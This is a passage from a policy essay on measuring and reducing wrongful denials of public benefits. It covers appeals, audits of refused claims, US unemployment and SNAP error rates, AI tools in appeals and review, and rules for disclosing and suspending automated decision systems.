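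More judges would help, but agencies could also send them fewer cases. In appeals about reviews of existing PIP awards, the department changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing 45% of the time. It could have done so at reconsideration and spared those claimants the wait. If a specialist read each new appeal within two weeks and could grant but not reject it, many strong cases would leave the queue at little risk to anyone else.

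Automatic outside review may also make agencies take the first appeal more seriously. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes straight to an independent reviewer. These insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% and 43% for plans in two other markets without this rule. HHS OIG has suggested that the rule explains part of the difference. The markets cover different people and treatments, so the comparison is only suggestive, but patients pay nothing for the outside review and don't have to fill in another form.

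Weak appeals take time from strong ones. A fee or a short deadline removes some weak appeals, but it selects people by money and stamina, which have little to do with whether they are entitled. A judge can dismiss a plainly hopeless appeal without a hearing, after checking that the claimant understood what evidence she needed. This takes longer than rejecting an appeal for an unpaid fee, but it addresses the merits.

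Appeals are most useful when agencies use each one to find similar mistakes. Suppose a software rule misreads one kind of payslip and wrongly refuses all 200 people who submit it. If 20 appeal and 16 win, an agency that corrects only those 16 cases leaves 184 people without their benefit. If it instead traces the fault after the third or fourth loss and searches its records for the same kind of payslip, it can correct nearly all 200 cases and won't need to hear the remaining appeals. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government accepted individual defeats but kept using the same method. A statute could require an agency that loses several appeals for the same reason to search for other people affected and report the result.

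The result of a successful appeal also has to last. The nH Predict plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth responded to successful appeals by immediately requesting new medical records and restarting the process, which the company denies. An agency should be free to review a patient who has recovered, but it should have to identify what has changed since she won her appeal.

### AI in appeals

Language models could raise the appeal rate more cheaply than lawyers can. Several American companies and volunteer groups offer tools that read a denial letter and draft an appeal to a health insurer. One of them, Claimable, has advertised a success rate of about 80%. Medicare Advantage patients who appeal win about as often overall, so this figure isn't proof that the tool improves anyone's chances. The tool may be more valuable for prompting appeals from people who would otherwise have given up.

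If such tools raised the appeal rate in the running example from 10% to 30%, the tribunal would correct 84 wrongful denials instead of 28. If rightly refused people used them as often, the tribunal would also receive 915 appeals instead of 305. Without more staff, the extra appeals could delay everyone's decision by months.

Bad drafting can also harm the claimant. In 2025 a judge of Britain's Upper Tribunal found that a barrister for two Honduran sisters seeking asylum had cited cases that didn't exist or didn't support his argument, apparently after using ChatGPT. The sisters had no easy way to notice the errors. A tool that helps a claimant set out the facts, find the missing document and meet the deadline is safer than one that writes legal argument, and most benefits appeals depend on the facts anyway.

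Judges and their staff use software too. The US Social Security Administration has a program called Insight that reads disability decisions and flags possible errors, such as a finding that a claimant could do a job her stated limitations would rule out. The judge then decides whether each one is an error. In a British tax case in 2025, Judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents, and said that he had checked the summaries and made the decision himself. The case was a dispute about disclosure that he decided without a hearing, so he did not have to judge whether a witness was telling the truth.

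Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals goes further, because it recommends the ruling. The referee who reviews the recommendation may be the last person to look at the facts of the claim, and the mammography experiment described earlier gives reason to doubt that she will notice when a plausible recommendation is wrong. Saving several hours on each appeal would shorten the wait for everyone. But the state could save much of that time with software that lists where each disputed fact comes up in the transcript, and let the referee write her own conclusion before she sees any recommendation.

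## Measuring wrongful denials that nobody reports

Appeals correct only a few wrongful denials, and an agency may have no record of the rest. Wrongful approvals leave more evidence, because the agency keeps paying those people and can check them again. Process A in the running example makes 350 wrongful denials and 300 wrongful approvals. Suppose appeals correct 28 of the wrongful denials and later checks find 150 of the wrongful approvals. A manager who saw only the 28 and the 150 would think the agency was far too generous and would probably tighten its checks.

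The same gap affects software, because an agency usually learns whether a claim was valid only if it approved the claim. Suppose staff decided 1,000 claims and refused 300, of which 60 were valid. Model X repeats every staff decision. Model Y differs only in approving 40 of the 60 valid claims that staff refused. Y is the better model, but if the agency tests both against the staff's decisions, X scores 100% and Y scores 96%. Testing them only on approved claims whose validity was later checked doesn't help either, because both models approve all of them.

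A model trained only on approved claims also has no data on the kinds of applicants staff always refused. If staff refused everyone whose medical records came from abroad, the model's score for the next such applicant is a guess based on people with other kinds of records. That guess may be badly wrong even if the model's scores are well calibrated for approved claims.

### How to audit refusals

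The agency can get the missing outcomes by investigating some of the claims it refused. A sound audit would work as follows.

1. Each week, the agency draws a random sample of all its refusals, including procedural denials and claims that people abandoned after a request for documents.
2. An investigator gathers the evidence afresh and contacts the claimant by phone, by letter or in person. If the agency refused her because a document was missing, rereading the file will only confirm that it is missing.
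3. A second official decides the claim without seeing the first decision or any software score. The agency mixes in some approved claims, so that she can't assume every file is a refusal.
4. The agency pays the people it wrongly refused, and publishes the error rate by group and by reason for refusal.

The approved claims also show how often the agency wrongly approves people, so one audit can measure the whole error profile.

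The second official will make mistakes too, and these can distort the result more than one might expect. Suppose she is as accurate as process A, so she refuses 5% of valid claims and approves 10% of invalid ones. Of A's 3,050 refusals, 350 are wrong, or 11.5%. If she redecided all of them, she would approve about 332 of the valid claims and 270 of the invalid ones, and the audit would report that nearly 20% were wrong. An agency that knows her error rates can correct for this:

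(0.198 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 0.115.

If it doesn't know them, it can have a more experienced official settle every case in which the first and second decisions differ. In asylum cases nobody may ever learn the truth, so even a careful fresh decision is only a second opinion.

### How many refusals to examine

If a sample of *n* refusals contains a share *p* of wrongful ones, the 95% interval for the true share is roughly

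*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 11.5% of 300 sampled refusals are wrong, the range for the true error rate is about 8% to 15%. That is precise enough to show that the agency has a serious problem, but not to show whether a reform has cut the rate from 11.5% to 10%. Halving the width of the range requires four times as many cases.

An audit that finds no errors in a sample of 300 refusals doesn't prove that the agency made none. If 1% of refusals were wrong, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time. An agency that refuses a million claims a year could pass this audit while wrongly refusing about 10,000 people.

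A general sample may include too few people from a small group to estimate how often they are wrongly refused. If 5% of refused claimants speak a particular language, a general sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. If two of those 15 refusals are wrong, the group's true rate of wrongful refusal could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The agency should sample such groups at a higher rate, then give their cases less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

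### The American audit of refused unemployment claims

The United States has run an audit much like this for years. Each state draws a random sample of refused unemployment claims every week, adding up to at least 150 a year for each of three types of refusal. Investigators review the agency's records and contact claimants, employers and anyone else with relevant information. The Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, a filing that explains the method, gives results for July 2022 to June 2023.

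| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Wrongly refused, with 95% interval | Audited cases without a claimant interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past earnings or hours too low | 1,430,307 | 11.3% ± 0.8 | 57% |
| How the job ended | 1,406,929 | 11.1% ± 0.7 | 49% |
| Other conditions, such as looking for work | 3,296,361 | 12.9% ± 0.7 | 43% |

Together these rates imply about 743,000 wrongful denials in a year, though one person may have received several. States had corrected about 16% of them, on appeal or on their own initiative, before the auditors examined the cases.

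The breakdown by reason can show an agency what to fix. *Workers Denied*, a National Employment Law Project guide to these figures (O'Rourke, 2025), examines Georgia's refusals for low earnings, 34.8% of which were wrongful. Incorrect earnings records accounted for 98% of the errors in those refusals. When auditors checked claims that Georgia had paid, the state's earnings records were right only half the time, compared with more than 85% nationally. Georgia therefore needs better wage reports from employers more than better-trained staff.

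California made an error in 97% of its refusals for low earnings, but only about 26% of those refusals were wrongful. In most of the others, the state hadn't properly checked whether the person's more recent earnings would qualify her, but those earnings wouldn't have qualified her anyway. An audit that didn't distinguish between the two figures would make California look either much worse or much better than it was. The state's sample contained only 134 such refusals, so the 26% could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction.

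The audit has several weaknesses. State employees investigate their own state's decisions, and they can see the original result. They check only the reason the agency gave, so they may count a denial as wrongful even if the worker was ineligible for another reason. The samples include only formal, documented refusals, so they leave out people who gave up partway through an application.

The most worrying weakness is that the auditors interviewed only about half of the refused claimants, compared with 81% of people whose claims were paid. Some of the rest had moved or gone back to work. Investigators still completed about 97% of these cases from other evidence, and the department says this is enough for an informed decision. But a woman who quit because her manager harassed her may be the only person willing to say so. The department calculates its error rates as if the missing cases were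 random, so the narrow intervals in the table don't account for this problem. If 11.5% of refusals are wrong among the half of claimants the auditors reach and 25% among the half they don't, the true rate is about 18%. Investigators could visit a small random sample of the people who didn't reply to find out whether the two groups differ.

These audits also provide evidence about wrongful approvals. In the same year, states overpaid 14.3% of the $26.9 billion they spent on unemployment benefits and underpaid 0.6%. The audit doesn't estimate the dollar value of wrongful denials, but O'Rourke cites a 1998 pilot study that estimated the loss at just over 3% of benefits paid. If that old estimate is still roughly right, states lose several times as much money to overpayments as workers lose to wrongful denials. This is a good reason to audit payments, though a dollar withheld from someone without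 a job may do more harm than a dollar overpaid. The published improper payment rate covers only paid claims, so a state official who watches only that figure won't see wrongful denials.

### How the food-aid payment rate can encourage refusals

The main US food-aid programme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), measures its two kinds of error separately. For the *payment error rate*, auditors re-examine a random sample of households that receive benefits. They add up overpayments and underpayments above a small tolerance ($56 in fiscal year 2024) and divide the total by the benefits paid. The US Department of Agriculture put the national rate for 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026).

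Refusals, terminations and suspensions have their own measure, the *case and procedural error rate*, which is the source of the 45% figure for 2023 given at the start. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* shows that 17% of the decisions were inaccurate. The other failures concerned unclear notices, late letters and faulty requests for documents. The 17% isn't quite a rate of wrongful denial, since a household refused for the wrong reason may have been ineligible for a different reason. State rates vary widely. In 2024 the overall rate was 18.4% in Idaho and 82.3% in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024*.

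In its own audit, New Mexico examined 811 SNAP refusals and closures in the 2025 fiscal year and found 139 invalid, or 17%. In 15 cases the agency had sent a notice to the wrong address, and in three it had refused or stopped benefits for lack of a document it already had. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026) sets a target of 1% for these errors and 6% for the payment error rate, which was 16.6%.

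Under the 2025 budget law, only the payment error rate will cost states money. From October 2027, a state with a rate of at least 6% but less than 8% must pay 5% of the cost of its SNAP benefits, and states with higher rates must pay more, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026). A state can use either its 2025 or its 2026 rate to set its share for the first year (OPB, *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon*, 2026). A Senate committee has backed a farm bill that would delay these charges.

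Suppose a state pays $100 million in benefits with $7 million of errors, so its error rate is 7% and it owes $5 million. Households with irregular wages receive $10 million of the total, including $2.5 million in overpayments. If the state asks them for so many payslips that they all drop out, it has $4.5 million of errors on $90 million of benefits. Its error rate falls to 5% and it owes nothing, while eligible households lose $7.5 million in food aid. If auditors counted that $7.5 million as an underpayment, the state would have $12 million of errors on $90 million of benefits, and its error rate would rise to about 13%.

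States do seem to be responding in this way. The think tank CBPP (2026) reports that some have tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get SNAP. There is still a reasonable case for charging states. They decide who gets SNAP but have never had to pay for the benefits, so they had little financial reason to prevent overpayments. Congress could keep the charge and count wrongful denials in the same error rate. Auditors would then have to work out what each refused household should have received, which means contacting people who have no obligation to reply.

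### What Chohlas-Wood's simulation leaves out

States can also lower the payment rate by correcting mistakes before they pay. Chohlas-Wood simulated this in the November 2026 study described earlier, which compared risk scores with AI flags that point to particular discrepancies. The study used SNAP's payment audits for 2022 to 2024. A model trained on the first two years estimated which households were likely to have payment errors, and the simulation used the 2024 cases to test different ways of choosing what to review.

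Of the 48 mainland states and Washington, D.C., 27 began with a rate of 6% or more.

| Method | Brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Risk scores alone | 25 of 27 |
| AI flags alone | 19 of 27 |
| Both together | 26 of 27 |

The sevenfold cost advantage of combining AI flags with risk scores is the median for the 25 places where risk scores alone also worked. AI flags alone quickly got California below 6% but not Massachusetts, where the AI couldn't detect enough of the errors. The costs cover reviewers' time at $40 an hour, before federal reimbursement, and exclude building the software and correcting the errors.

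Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI flags by taking the errors auditors had recorded, randomly removing some and adding false ones, so no AI system read any case files. Flags alone brought between 14 and 27 places below 6%, depending on which kinds of error AI was assumed to detect. The combined method kept its cost advantage in most places, which makes it a good candidate for a real trial.

The study's data cover only households that received benefits, which is its main limitation for measuring wrongful denials. The public files also omit recipients whom auditors found ineligible. The study therefore can't show whether AI flags would prevent or cause refusals. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges this and adds that wrong flags could lead to burdensome requests for documents. Suppose the software flags 10,000 households and 2,000 of the flags are false. If staff ask all 2,000 for more papers and 10% don't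 reply, 200 households could lose food aid because of a software error. The payment error rate would then no longer count them, and the trial might appear to have succeeded. A state that tests such a tool should randomly choose which applications it screens, and compare how many eligible households end up with benefits in each group.

The simulation does give states a reason not to tighten access. In most of its scenarios, the reviews needed to get below 6% cost much less than even the smallest penalty.

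### When a lopsided error profile should trigger disclosure

Agencies and vendors often keep the workings of their systems secret, saying that disclosure would help cheats or competitors. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that agencies and vendors may also be hiding poor work. They are supposed to act for the public, but they have their own interests, and the public can't easily see what choices they made. Cofone and Strandburg propose requiring them to publish error profiles for socially important systems, because error rates reveal nothing useful to a cheat or a competitor.

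If the error profile is lopsided, the agency would have to justify it or disclose more about the data and design. Cofone and Strandburg accept two kinds of justification. One error may do more harm than the other. Wrongly refusing a family food aid, for example, may be worse than wrongly granting it, so a system that makes more wrongful approvals than wrongful denials may be the better choice. Or one error may be much harder or more expensive to prevent. Cofone and Strandburg are more suspicious if an agency makes many wrongful denials because its overseers notice only wrongful approvals, a situation the SNAP penalty creates.

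An agency would also have to disclose when its errors harm one group more than another, even if the total error rates were equal. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had similar overall error rates for black and white defendants, but its mistakes more often counted against black defendants and in favour of white ones. Where full disclosure really would help people cheat, the agency could give the sensitive details to an oversight body or ombudsman and publish the rest.

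The proposal needs a clearer definition of "lopsided". Process A wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims and wrongly approves 10% of invalid ones, so it leans towards approval by rate but slightly towards refusal by number, with 350 wrongful denials and 300 wrongful approvals. Random errors can also be lopsided by number, although Cofone and Strandburg expect them to be symmetric. If chance reversed 5% of all correct decisions in the running example, the agency would make 350 wrongful denials and 150 wrongful approvals. A balanced profile can also be wrong if a wrongful denial does nine times as much harm as a wrongful approval. It would be better to compare each profile with the ratio of harms that legislators have published, and to require an explanation when the agency could have chosen a threshold that did less harm at that ratio.

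Cofone and Strandburg suggest that an agency could at least estimate the profile from a model's training or test data. For entitlement claims, this estimate would often miss wrongful denials, because the data may record every past refusal as correct. The disclosure rule therefore depends on a proper audit of refusals.

### When to suspend a tool, and who should decide

Disclosure won't stop a faulty system from wrongly refusing more people, so the legislature should set a limit on wrongful denials before an agency starts using a tool. If the tool exceeds the limit, the agency must stop using it to refuse or flag claims. The limit should apply to the share of valid claims refused, because the share of refusals that are wrong also depends on what share of applicants have valid claims.

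The limit on wrongful refusals, above which the agency must switch the software off, has to be realistic. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims without the software and 3% with it. A limit of 2% would force the agency to switch it off, and the rate would go back up to 5%. Suspension can also create a backlog, so the agency should keep automatic approvals running unless they are faulty too.

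An audit may not give a clear answer. For process A, the sample of 300 refusals suggests that the agency wrongly refuses between 3.5% and 6.5% of valid claims. If the limit is 4%, the agency could say that nobody has proved a breach, while claimants could say that the agency hasn't shown the tool is safe. The agency should have to show that the tool is safe, because it chose the tool and can afford a larger sample. Examining 1,200 refusals would narrow the range to about 4.3% to 5.7%, which is above the limit. Until the larger audit is finished, staff should decide refusals without the tool.

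For some faults, an agency should pause a tool without waiting for a sample of cases. If software invents evidence or misreads every payslip from a large employer, a single confirmed case justifies a pause while someone looks for others. A missed audit should also trigger a pause, because otherwise an agency could avoid suspension by no longer measuring errors. The Home Office has already stopped testing its asylum search tool.

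The agency's head should be able to suspend a tool at once, but shouldn't be the only person with that power. An agency with a backlog has a strong reason to keep its software running. Australia's government kept averaging incomes long after tribunals began rejecting the practice. Courts can order an agency to stop, but a case may take years. Inspectors can act more quickly because they can examine many files at once, but if they can only make recommendations, they depend on the agency to follow them.

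An independent auditor or ombudsman should therefore run the audit and be able to suspend a tool for, say, 60 days. The agency could challenge the suspension before a tribunal, which would also have to approve any extension. The power would be narrow, which matters because critics may object that it lets an unelected official interfere with a programme millions rely on. The auditor couldn't change who is entitled to a benefit or stop anyone's payment, and the legislature would already have set the limit that the tool had broken.
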